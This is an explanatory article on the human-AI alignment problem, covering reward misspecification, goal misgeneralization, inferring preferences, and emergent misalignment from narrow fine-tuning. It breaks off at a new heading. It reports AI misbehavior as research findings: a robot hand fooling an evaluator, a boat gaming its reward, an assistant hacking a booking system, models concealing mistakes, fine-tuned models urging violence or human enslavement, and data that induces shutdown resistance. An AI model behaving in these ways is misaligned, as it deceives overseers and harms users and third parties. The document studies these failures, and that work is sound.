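# Human-AI alignment: the mismatch between what a person wants and what a trained system does

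## What is the human-AI alignment problem?

Human-AI alignment is the match between what one person wants and what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does on that person's behalf, and the human-AI alignment problem is the failure of that match. The problem arises when developers train a system on partial evidence of what people prefer, someone uses it in situations the training never covered, and it does something that person did not want. The concern goes back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people should be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire" (quoted in Großmann, 2026, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*).

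The human-AI alignment problem is the mismatch between what a person wants and what a trained system does. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) uses the term this way and distinguishes it from society-AI alignment, which involves the preferences of many people at once. Nay calls the society-wide problem even more intractable, but aligning a system with one person is also hard because of how these systems learn.

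### How a system learns what people want

When a robot hand learns to grasp a ball, the arrangement of the hand, the ball and the room at any moment is called a state. An action is what the hand does next, such as closing a finger. A policy is the rule the system uses to pick an action in each state. A reward function gives a number to each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy toward actions that bring a high total reward. Deployment begins when the system is put to use for a principal, the person or organization on whose behalf it acts. For a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the next piece of text.

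It is hard to write a formula for a good grasp, and harder to write one for a helpful answer, so developers often train systems on human judgments instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people first compare outputs and pick the better one. Developers then use these choices to train a reward model, a second system that learns to score the preferred output higher. Finally, they optimize the original system, adjusting it over many rounds until its outputs score well with the reward model. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the system directly on the comparisons, while Constitutional AI generates the feedback from written principles. Großmann points out that with any of these methods, the system has to generalize from a finite set of preferences, examples or principles to situations it did not meet in training.

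A preference model is whatever stands in for the person during training, whether a formula, a reward model or a set of principles. Its score is a proxy, a measurable objective that takes the place of what the person values. A system can score well on the proxy without doing what the person wants. Nay recounts a case in which a human evaluator watched a robot hand through a camera and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Training produced a hand that hovered between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp to the evaluator and so earned the reward. Experienced researchers had designed the training carefully, in a tightly controlled setting, and still had not prevented this flaw, although it looks simple to fix once noticed.

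### Nay's definition

One way to rule out the mismatch would be to state the value of every action in every state beforehand, but nobody does this because there are too many combinations. A living room described by twenty yes-or-no facts, such as whether the door is open or the child is asleep, has 2²⁰ possible states, just over a million. If a household robot has ten possible actions, there are more than ten million state-action pairs. A person who rated one pair a second, day and night, would need about four months, and describing a room well would take far more than twenty facts.

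Nay points out that people can specify values for only a small set of state-action pairs. Machine learning is meant to work despite this limit. Developers train a system on some pairs and rely on it to choose well in states it has not met. The reward function is therefore a proxy for the person's preferences over all actions in all states, and it will omit some things the person cares about. Training also covers only a sparse sample of the states that may arise in the future. Even a perfect reward function would not fix this, because what a system learns to do depends on the states it explored as well as the rewards it received there. Developers therefore deploy a system that has learned only part of what people prefer, and the human-AI alignment problem is "the resulting mismatch between what a human wants and what an AI does."

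Let U(s, a) be the value the person would place on action a in state s, R(s, a) the reward, and π(s) the action the policy picks. Training uses the rewards in the states it visits to shape π. A mismatch appears in a state s of deployment when some available action a has U(s, a) > U(s, π(s)), meaning the person would have preferred a to the action the system picked. This condition does not include R, so a system can collect all the available reward and still fail the person, as the hovering hand did.

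For some narrow tasks, a reward function can capture what designers want, so Nay's claim that it is "inevitably" a proxy is too strong. A chess program, for example, can be rewarded for winning, which is what its designers want from the game, and the rules fix every position it can encounter. Großmann denies that alignment is solvable in general but grants that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. Alignment becomes harder as tasks become more open-ended, because neither the goal nor the range of situations has a clear boundary.

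### Where the mismatch enters

Nay takes the person's preferences as given and asks how much of them training captures. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, start earlier, with the person working out what to ask for. They borrow from the economics of delegation, in which a principal hands a task to an agent. Economists usually suppose that the agent is a worker with goals of her own, and they ask which incentives will get her to serve the principal's goals. With an AI system, the more basic question is how to give the agent goals that lead to what the principal wants. In both settings, the principal has to leave the agent some discretion, because she delegates to draw on abilities, knowledge or time that she lacks. But that discretion causes harm when the agent's goals diverge from hers.

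Korinek and Balwit call the one-person case direct alignment. They describe a chain that runs from the actions the principal desires to the goals she desires, then to the goals the system pursues, and finally to the actions the system takes. A mismatch can occur at any of the three links.

The principal first has to identify her goal. People's wishes are often vague and compete with each other, and a goal that is too narrow will crowd out others the same person holds. Korinek and Balwit imagine Mark, who builds a recommendation model to maximize engagement on a social network and is dismayed to find that it also increases political polarization. The system achieved the goal he gave it, but that goal left out something he cared about.

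Once a person knows what she wants, she has to convey it to the system. Tim, getting ready for a party at 11 p.m., tells the AI assistant on his phone to "call Jon," and the call wakes his boss. Tim meant his brother, who is listed in his contacts as "Jonathan." A human assistant would have known not to call a work contact at that hour and that "Jon" might be short for "Jonathan." Tim knew what he wanted and the phone had no trouble placing the call, but his instruction left out too much of what he knew.

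More exact instructions help less than one might hope. Nay cites an experiment in which fifty-two programmers each wrote code to enforce simple speed limits. Given the same real-world driving data, their programs differed significantly in the number and type of tickets they issued.

Lastly, the system has to turn the goal into action. Korinek and Balwit write that this step can fail because of software bugs or because the system behaves unreliably in circumstances that differ from its training. In their example, Ted wants a résumé screener free of racial bias, so he leaves race out of the training data. The system picks up the bias anyway, through names, addresses and schools that correlate with race.

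Ted's case could also be classed under conveying the goal, because he wanted fair decisions but gave the system a record of unfair ones to learn from. Korinek and Balwit warn that the steps do not separate cleanly in practice. The scheme works better as a checklist for diagnosis than as a way of sorting failures into kinds. Someone using it to diagnose the problem with Tim's phone would look at what the assistant knew about his contacts and the time of day, rather than at the quality of the phone line.

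### Intent, outcome and mutual adaptation

Under some definitions of alignment, Tim's phone may not have been misaligned. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop learning from human feedback, defined "intent alignment" as the property that an AI system is trying to do what its operator wants it to do. If Tim's assistant works by estimating whom he wants to reach, and the estimate was wrong, then it tried to do what he wanted and made a mistake, so it counts as aligned. If it instead matches the spoken name to the nearest entry in his contact list, and would do so whatever information it had about his evening, then it was only trying to match names, and the same call to his boss counts as misaligned.

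A definition based on outcomes does not require this inquiry. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, whom Korinek and Balwit quote, calls a system impact aligned if it takes no action that people would judge bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic. Tim judges the call a problem, if a small one, so the assistant fails regardless of how it chose the number. The assistant also fails under Nay's definition, which compares what a person wants with what the system does. Korinek and Balwit's position is somewhere in between, since they define direct alignment by the goals a system pursues but add that its actions are what ultimately matter to the principal.

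The argument for the intent definition is that it separates two failures that need different remedies. If the assistant was trying to work out what Tim wanted, better information about his contacts and habits will improve it, and the same design would have it ask Tim when it is unsure. If it was pursuing something else, better information only makes it more effective at that, which matters a great deal once a system can do more than place phone calls.

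The drawback is that someone has to decide what a machine is trying to do. Korinek and Balwit propose to speak of a system's goals whenever this is useful, much as a driver infers that a pedestrian walking straight up to a crosswalk means to cross. One call to the wrong person is weaker evidence. It fits the estimating assistant and the name-matching assistant equally well, and only many more calls, or a look inside the system, would show which of them Tim owns. In the extreme case, a system may act consistently to satisfy an entirely false picture of Tim's wishes, and whether it is then trying to do what Tim wants depends largely on how one describes it.

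Research on human-computer interaction has added a two-way notion of alignment, which Shen and colleagues define in *Position* (2024) as two connected processes. Aligning AI to humans means using people's specifications to train, steer and customize systems. Aligning humans to AI means helping people understand, criticize and adapt to the systems they work with. On this view, both Tim and his phone contributed to the failure, because the assistant lacked a fact about his brother and Tim did not know how the assistant resolves names. If he learned to say "Jonathan" or to check the screen before the call goes through, that would count as progress in alignment, just as a change to the software would.

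Some later work treats mutual adaptation as a design goal. *Co-Alignment* (2025) had both sides adapt to each other during a shared task, within a mathematical limit on how much they could change. It reports that this raised robustness in unfamiliar conditions by 23%, and that the communication protocols that emerged outperformed handcrafted ones by 84%. Surrogates stood in for people and communication was limited to discrete signals, so the results are still limited evidence of how people would adapt.

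The paper raises the question of how far an AI system should be allowed to shape human behavior, which also matters for how alignment is defined. If a change in the person counts as alignment, the mismatch can disappear because Tim has stopped using nicknames. That is harmless, but it would be less so if he had changed his opinions to suit the system. Intent and outcome definitions hold the person's want fixed and define alignment by whether the system aims at it or meets it, which makes it easier to detect when the mismatch has disappeared because the person changed.

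### Malfunction, lack of skill and misuse

Read literally, Nay's definition covers every case in which a system does something other than what the person wanted, including a phone that drops a call because of a loose wire. It helps to set malfunctions like this aside, because the system is failing to work as designed, and someone can repair it without learning more about what Tim wants.

Lack of skill is harder to tell from mismatch, since both leave a working system that disappoints. One test is to imagine giving the system more skill while keeping its preference model the same. A hand too clumsy to grasp the ball would get better at grasping it, but the hovering hand would only hover more convincingly. Nay cites research by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in which more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. Since extra skill made those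 results worse, lack of skill cannot have been the cause.

When a system fails in conditions its training never included, the test doesn't clearly show whether it is pursuing the wrong goal or pursuing the right one badly. Korinek and Balwit count such cases as failures of implementation and note that some people would not call them alignment failures, whereas Nay treats sparse training as half of the problem. Fixing the failure depends on knowing whether the system needs more evidence of what the person wants or more practice at doing it.

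In deliberate misuse, the system does what its principal wants, and the principal wants something harmful, so there is no mismatch between them. A system can be directly aligned, in Korinek and Balwit's sense, regardless of how it affects third parties. For example, a sales system that manipulates consumers into buying goods on false pretexts is directly aligned with a seller who asked for that. The consumers have a serious complaint, but it is about society-AI alignment.

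### Fixing the standard before the outcome

Judging that a system did not do what someone wanted requires a statement of what that person wanted, and people often supply that statement afterwards. Großmann argues that this makes claims of misalignment very hard to test. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and the word may refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. Once something has gone wrong, people can nearly always choose a sense in which the result was unintended, so "misaligned" comes to mean "turned out badly." Großmann proposes specifying the intention, or any other chosen target, before the outcome and independently of it.

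Tim's call shows what the rule changes. If the phone had rung Jonathan, as Tim wished, and Jonathan had fallen on the stairs on his way to answer, the result would have been far worse than an irritated boss, but the phone would still have done what Tim wanted. If it had instead dialed the boss, whose phone was switched off, there would have been a mismatch even though nobody was harmed.

Großmann compares this with negligence law, under which an act is judged by what was knowable at the time. His example is an AI system that invents the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. The system might reasonably count as aligned by the intentions and knowledge of that year. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, a standard based on consequences would reclassify the system as misaligned long after it had acted. Such a standard also doesn't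 settle how long to wait before judging.

The standard can be fixed in advance without being a complete list of verdicts, so the rule is compatible with Nay's starting point that people cannot say in advance what they want in every state. Tim did not need a policy on late calls to colleagues. It is enough that the question "which Jon do you mean?" had an answer at 11 p.m., and that the answer did not depend on who picked up. Sometimes the person would have had no answer even then, and the rule gives no verdict. Großmann takes this kind of ambiguity as one sign that human intentions are a poorly specified target.

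Developers have begun to publish their own standards. In September 2026, OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company defines misalignment as behavior inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. The reported cases include models that concealed mistakes and models that uploaded files to the internet to create citations. Großmann notes that such definitions apply whether or not any harm follows.

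Instructions and safety constraints can be recorded before a model acts, as Großmann's rule requires. "Intended goals" is a looser term and doesn't specify whose intentions count. Korinek and Balwit treat a system's creator and operator as one party for convenience, but admit they may be different people. When they are, a model that refuses a user's request because of a developer's constraint is aligned by the developer's standard but not by the user's.

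## Why does training leave a gap between the system and the person?

Nay attributes the mismatch to a preference model that leaves out things the person cares about and to training that covers too few of the situations the system will meet. These causes need different remedies. A more complete reward helps only if training includes situations where the additions matter, and adding situations doesn't help if the reward is wrong in all of them.

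### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare writing a reward function with writing a contract, which economists and legal scholars have theorized about for decades. A principal who hires an agent would ideally write a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that sets the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. The agent could then do best for himself only by doing what the principal wants. A perfect reward function would likewise assign the correct reward to every action in every state.

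Almost nobody writes contracts that spell out everything the parties intend. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe an agreement to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but neither side means that the seller must deliver even if a hurricane wipes out the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

Some gaps arise because the parties did not think of a case. Economists call this bounded rationality, and its counterpart in AI is a reward that ignores side effects its designers never imagined. For example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game and did not anticipate that a boat could score well without racing. The boat ran up a high score by circling around targets and never finished the race.

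Other gaps are deliberate. The parties to a contract may reasonably decide that a rare contingency isn't worth the time needed to think it through and draft a term for it. A designer makes the same choice when she stops adding terms to a reward function because each new one takes engineering work and covers fewer cases than the last.

Contracts also omit things that a court cannot verify at reasonable cost, which economists call non-contractible. An employer may care whether a nurse is kind, for example, but the contract covers hours and duties instead. Similarly, AI designers cannot implement some rewards with known techniques. The designer of a tutoring program may want students to stay curious but have only quiz scores to reward. According to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, such limits led researchers to methods that infer a reward from people's behavior or feedback.

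Sometimes the parties leave a contract incomplete because they expect to know more later. They plan to renegotiate, or they rely on a court to fill the gap with better information than they have now. Designers likewise release a system and plan to revise its reward after seeing it at work. An incomplete reward can then be better than a complete one built on guesses. But the system may do harm before the revision, so the designer has to weigh that risk against what she would learn by waiting.

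The comparison is weakest for gaps that come from bargaining. A seller may keep quiet about a contingency because raising it would reveal what he knows, but a machine does not negotiate its reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a partial parallel in designers who hide information from a system, such as which setting its training data came from, so that it generalizes better. They also suggest that a much more capable system might withhold information to keep its current reward if it predicted that people would rewrite it.

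Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude from the parallels between rewards and contracts that reward misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable." The comparison holds up well because the argument rests mostly on the limits of the people who write rewards, and a programmer has no more foresight or spare time than a lawyer. Economists know that complete contracts are out of reach, so they study which incomplete ones work best. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI researchers to do the same for rewards.

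A trained system can come into conflict with its designer even though its goal comes from her and it has no interests of its own, as a human agent would. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield grant that the relationship is cooperative in principle, but the system acts on the reward as written. Wherever that reward differs from what the designer values, the system can score well while acting against her interests, and she has to work against it to get what she wants. This happened with the racing boat, which had no motives of its own.

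### A feature that training never varied

Learning a reward from someone's choices saves her from having to write it down, but the choices can leave a great deal undecided. Suppose a traveler has an AI assistant that books her flights. The value she places on a flight, in dollars, is

U = −price − 50 × hours + 150 × refundable,

where "refundable" is 1 for a ticket she can cancel and 0 for one she cannot. An hour of flying costs her as much as $50 would, and the option to cancel is worth $150 to her. The assistant learns from her past choices between pairs of flights, all made on a company website that lists only refundable fares.

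In each of those pairs, refundability adds 150 to the value of both flights and so cancels out. A weight of 150, 0 or −1,000 would therefore predict all of her choices equally well. Training never changes this weight, so if it starts at 0, it stays there. The assistant then learns R = −price − 50 × hours, which matches her choices perfectly.

Then she asks it to book on the open market, where it finds two three-hour flights.

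| Flight | Price | Hours | Refundable | Assistant's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 3 | Yes | −550 | −400 |
| B | 320 | 3 | No | −470 | −470 |

The assistant books B, which is $80 cheaper, but the traveler would have preferred A. Her regret, the value she loses because the assistant did not choose what was best for her, is 70. The assistant had zero training error, and testing it on more of her choices from the company website would not have revealed the problem, because the same term would have canceled there too.

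The assistant would have booked A if it had learned any weight above 80. A single past choice of a flight like A over one like B would have ruled out every weight below 80. The assistant therefore needed a record of her choices that included some non-refundable tickets, not a longer record. The loss here is small because the assistant was choosing between only two flights, but an omitted feature can cause a very large loss when there are more options and the system optimizes harder.

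In her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) gives the example of a robot that saw no lava in training, so it has no reason to rate lava as good or bad when it finds some on the way to its goal. She says the problem is harder to notice when a feature does appear in training, but only in small amounts. A little persuasion may help a tutoring system, so people approve of it. The reward model then gives persuasion a positive weight and never learns that people object to a lot of it.

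Dragan proposes that the system track how uncertain it is about the reward instead of settling on a single estimate. An assistant that recorded the weight on refundability as unknown rather than zero would have had reason to ask before booking B. But she warns that this does not help when people's feedback is systematically biased.

### Telling preferences from mistakes

More varied choices would have corrected the assistant's model, but only because this traveler chooses in line with her own values. People often fail to do so because they forget things, underrate the future and plan only a few steps ahead. A system that learns from their behavior therefore has to work out which of their choices reflect what they want.

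Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior reveals little about what a person wants. They describe a person by her reward function R, which represents what she wants, and her planner p, which turns R into behavior and contains all of her biases. Both are unknown to an observer, who sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). If the traveler keeps booking 6 a.m. flights, she may like early departures, or she may prefer to sleep but be bad at imagining the next morning when she books.

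Armstrong and Mindermann first show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the policy. Since this works for every reward function, behavior alone rules out none of them. The result assumes that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every state, so, unlike in the problem with the flights, watching her for longer or in more places does not help. They also apply an earlier theorem to show that whatever a system does under this kind of ignorance, some reward function gives it a regret at least half as large as the worst possible.

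Scientists face a similar difficulty whenever many theories fit the same data, and they usually respond by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask whether simplicity would pick out the right combination of planner and reward. They measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair. Three absurd explanations of the traveler turn out to be very short:

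- She wants nothing at all, and her planner simply produces the behavior she shows.
- She is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she does, with a reward of 1 for each action she takes and 0 for every other.
- She is perfectly anti-rational. She wants the reverse of everything she does and always picks the worst option available.

A program for any of these needs only a few instructions beyond a description of her behavior. Every explanation has to generate that behavior, so none can be much shorter than the description. A sensible explanation, in which she has values and human biases that interfere with them, takes longer to write down. If someone finds one, reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back gives another explanation of the same behavior, of about the same length. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore doesn't settle whether she wants something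 or wants to avoid it.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge a weakness in this argument. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could devise a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. They therefore call their results on simplicity semi-formal and claim them only for "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely. Simplicity still seems unlikely to identify the sensible account in practice, because anyone choosing a language to favor that account would already need to know which one it was.

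Learning what people want is still possible despite their result. People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes, so they must share assumptions about what others value and how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that someone has to build them into the system, because it cannot deduce them from observation. If these assumptions are wrong, the preference model will be wrong too.

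A common assumption is that people are noisily rational. Under this model, the probability that someone chooses an option is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's value to her and β measures how reliably she picks the better one. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always chooses the best option. Her mistakes are random, and the more value a mistake would lose her, the less likely she is to make it.

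Suppose the traveler would be $50 better off with a 9 a.m. departure than with a 6 a.m. one at the same fare. For two options, the model sets the odds of choosing one over the other at exp(β × the difference in value). When β is 0.02 per dollar, it predicts that she will book the early flight by mistake about 27% of the time. In fact, she books it nine times out of ten, because she books in the evening and underrates how tired she will be. Under the model, odds of nine to one imply a difference of ln 9 / 0.02, or about $110, in favor of the early flight. This estimate is off by $160 and has the wrong sign, and more evenings of the same behavior would only make the system more confident in it.

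Armstrong and Mindermann point to this weakness when they write that repeated suboptimal actions distort the inference. Other researchers have modeled particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred people's preferences alongside them. How well this works depends on whether the researchers have picked the right biases.

Honest ratings can mislead a system in the same way as choices. Dragan imagines asking an assistant for a table at a restaurant that is fully booked. The assistant hacks the booking system and puts her name over someone else's reservation. She sees that she has a table and gives the assistant a thumbs up, which she would not have done if she had known how it got the table. In another of her examples, a person who wants to be free of an addiction approves, in the moment, of responses that feed it.

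### Instructions and a wrong picture of the system

A person can state her goal in plain words and still face these problems. Mechergui and Sreedharan, in *Goal Alignment*, study a setting with no reward functions and no chance events. A goal is a list of facts that should be true at the end, and the robot looks for the most efficient sequence of actions that makes them true. Misalignment still occurs because people choose their instructions according to what they expect the robot to do, and those expectations can be wrong.

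In an example from Mechergui and Sreedharan, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The easiest plan uses the nearest tea leaves, which are poor ones left at the bottom of a cupboard. The user wanted good tea and either forgot to say so or didn't consider that the robot might use anything else. Mechergui and Sreedharan call a stated goal misaligned when the robot has some plan that achieves it but not the person's true goal.

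The user then tells the robot to make the tea by fetching the ladder, climbing it and taking the good leaves from the top. She doesn't know that the robot cannot climb ladders. A robot that only followed instructions would be stuck. But if the robot knows what she believes about it, it can work out the situation she expected her plan to produce, with tea made from good leaves and a ladder standing by the cupboard. Her goal must be some part of that situation. The robot can ask whether she cares about the leaves, the ladder or both, and then find its own way to the leaves.

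The robot does better asking about particular facts than asking general questions. If it asks the user whether tea is all she needs, she will say yes, because it would never occur to her to add that tea should contain water. Mechergui and Sreedharan design their method to ask as few of the specific questions as possible.

This account depends on the robot having a model of what the user believes about it, which is a strong assumption. Without that model, the robot can only treat the instruction about the ladder as a request for something it can't do. Tim may also have misunderstood his phone when he told it to "call Jon". If he expected it to take the late hour into account, his instruction was reasonable.

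### Goal misgeneralization

In all of these cases, the preference model or the instruction was flawed. But a system can also learn the wrong thing from a reward that is right in every training situation. Training selects policies that perform well in those situations. If two policies perform equally well there for different reasons, the reward does not favor either one, and which one the system learns depends on chance and on which is easier to learn.

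*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple arcade-style game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. In the training levels, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in test levels, the agent ran skillfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

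Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, much as every flight in the traveler's record was refundable. The assistant's learned reward was wrong about non-refundable flights, while the reward in CoinRun was still correct in the new levels, where it would have given the agent nothing for reaching the wall. But by then training was over, and the agent had learned to run right.

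Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. An agent in unfamiliar conditions still acts capably, but it appears to be optimizing a different reward and so earns little of the intended one. The word "appears" matters because the same behavior can fit more than one goal, as with Tim's phone. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for a tall wall instead of moving right. Further experiments supported the "move right" description, but an agent can meet the definition without anyone finding a goal inside it. The formal test is whether the behavior looks more like that of an agent pursuing some reward than that of an unoptimized policy.

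When just 2% of the CoinRun training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent became much better at going for the coin, and more randomization helped further. The original levels varied a great deal in layout, which made the agent good at getting through levels it had not seen. But the coin was always by the wall, so the agent could not learn from those levels which of the two it was supposed to reach.

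Success rates can hide this kind of failure. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right got the coin in 59.13% of levels where it could be elsewhere. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%. An agent can hit many coins just by passing through a level, and the difference of 3.63 percentage points may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

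Two other experiments by Langosco and colleagues show different ways a goal can go wrong. In one, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of the runs the researchers counted. Nothing in training had settled whether the shape or the color mattered. In the other, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was useful. When later placed in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless.

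Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning and made the definition stricter. The system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, so that its failure cannot be due to lack of skill. Their main example is an agent that had to visit colored spheres in the right order. During training, another bot always showed it the order, and the agent learned to follow the bot. When the researchers replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it could observe that it was losing points.

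In another test, with its view turned upside down, the agent got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent. This was also a failure to generalize, but a less harmful one, because an agent that does nothing scores about zero instead of steadily losing points by following the wrong guide. A system that stays competent while pursuing the wrong goal can do more harm than one that breaks down.

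A language model showed the same pattern without any change to its weights. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of arithmetic problems with two unknown values each. In every example, the correct solution had the model ask for the values before giving the answer. Gopher then handled problems with one or three unknowns, but when asked to work out 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?"

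Unlike in the coin example, training may include evidence that distinguishes the intended goal from a similar one, but that evidence may have too little effect. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned points by collecting apples while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields for protection. It trained in episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always around. In episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and ate fewer apples as a result. It had never received a reward for a shield, so in principle it could have learned that shields were only a means of protection. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included some time without monsters, did not make this mistake.

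Training on the right situations therefore helps, but someone has to find them. The method in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) aims to make the system's largest regret as small as possible, and it does not assume that designers know beforehand which wrong goal a system might learn. It does assume that they can train the system in situations where the intended goal and the wrong one lead to different behavior, and that the reward is reliable there. The paper acknowledges that the reward may be wrong in such unusual cases. A designer with limited foresight is also most likely to overlook these cases, so the two causes of the gap can reinforce each other.

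### Narrow training in language models

Researchers have since deliberately reproduced the coin-and-wall problem in language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. All the labels and facts in the data were correct, but the model learned to choose by position instead of by content, and its written reasoning no longer matched the option it selected.

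*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trained a model on 4,038 restaurant reviews, filtered so that all the positive ones mentioned ambiance and none of the negative ones did. The model learned a shortcut, predicting that a review was positive whenever it mentioned ambiance. Without the 4,279 test reviews that broke this pattern, the model would have looked as if it had learned to judge reviews.

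These models made mistakes on the task they had trained for, but training can also change how a model behaves on subjects that its training data never mentioned. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on new examples. These were 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0% for the original model. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and when a user said she was tired of her husband, it suggested hiring a hitman.

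Models trained on secure code did not show this effect, which Betley and colleagues call emergent misalignment. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, say for a class on security. Since the code was identical in that comparison, Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the apparent intent behind the answers. A programmer who gives someone vulnerable code without warning looks malicious, unless that person asked for it.

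Betley and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralization because the harmful answers are scattered across subjects and do not serve any recognizable goal. The training examples were also harmful, whereas the CoinRun reward was correct. Even so, both kinds of failure depend on behavior that training does not specify. Six thousand programming answers do not determine how a model should respond to a question about marriage, but fine-tuning on them changed those responses too.

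The size of the effect depends on the model and the questions. Betley and colleagues report misaligned answers in about 50% of cases for the newer GPT-4.1 and almost none in weaker models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its misaligned rate from 0.0 to 40.7. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original eight questions were picked afterwards because they brought out interesting behavior. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate for GPT-4o was 6% rather than 20%.

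Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and on twelve openly available models. They trained each open model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, then had each version complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one that begins with being betrayed by a trusted person. They counted a model as affected only if the insecure version was significantly more misaligned than the secure one, which controls for general damage from fine-tuning. GPT-4o showed the effect again. Of the open models, only two showed it in both runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three more showed it in one run.

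Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, they could have stopped training before it appeared and kept at least 90% of the new skill. Betley and colleagues had been pessimistic about such simple fixes because the skill and the misalignment were closely linked in their experiments. But they had tracked training in a model with 32 billion parameters, well below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Early stopping looks promising for large models, but developers can use it only if they test for misalignment during training.

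Some of the spread to other subjects is predictable. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how close each test question lay to the harmful training data in the original model's internal representation. Closer questions tended to get more harmful answers after training. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. Format matters too, since Betley and colleagues got more misaligned answers from their insecure-code models when they asked for replies in the form of code. Both results fit the view that fine-tuning changes behavior most near its examples, although what is "near" for a language model may not match what a person would expect.

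Other results suggest caution about any single explanation. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it depends heavily on superficial features of the data. Earlier work had reported that a little further training quickly restores good behavior, but most of that recovery disappeared when they controlled for response length. The type of misalignment also varies with the training data. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice make directly harmful recommendations. The paper considers it an open question why narrow training has such broad effects, because researchers have supported each explanation with different models and data, which prevents them from testing one against another.

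A developer might try to avoid such effects by reading the training data carefully first. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They used automated search to build 6,575 small datasets that read like ordinary training material but cause one of eight unwanted behaviors, such as resisting shutdown. They then showed machine learning researchers examples from 64 datasets and asked them to predict a behavior that each would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time on the same datasets.

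The search targeted data whose effects were hard to foresee, so the researchers would probably predict the effects of a typical dataset more accurately. But developers also come across such data by accident. Ye and colleagues mention a commercial model whose training on business skills made it less honest. Reading the examples would have given little warning of that, so a developer also has to test the trained model on subjects the examples don't cover.

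## What does it cost the person when an incomplete preference model is optimized?

The travel assistant that gave no weight to refundability cost its user $70 on one booking. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when optimizing an incomplete proxy is certain to leave the person worse off and when the loss has no limit. Other researchers have measured how far developers can optimize a proxy before results decline, and whether more capable systems make the decline larger or smaller.

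### Many attributes and a shorter proxy

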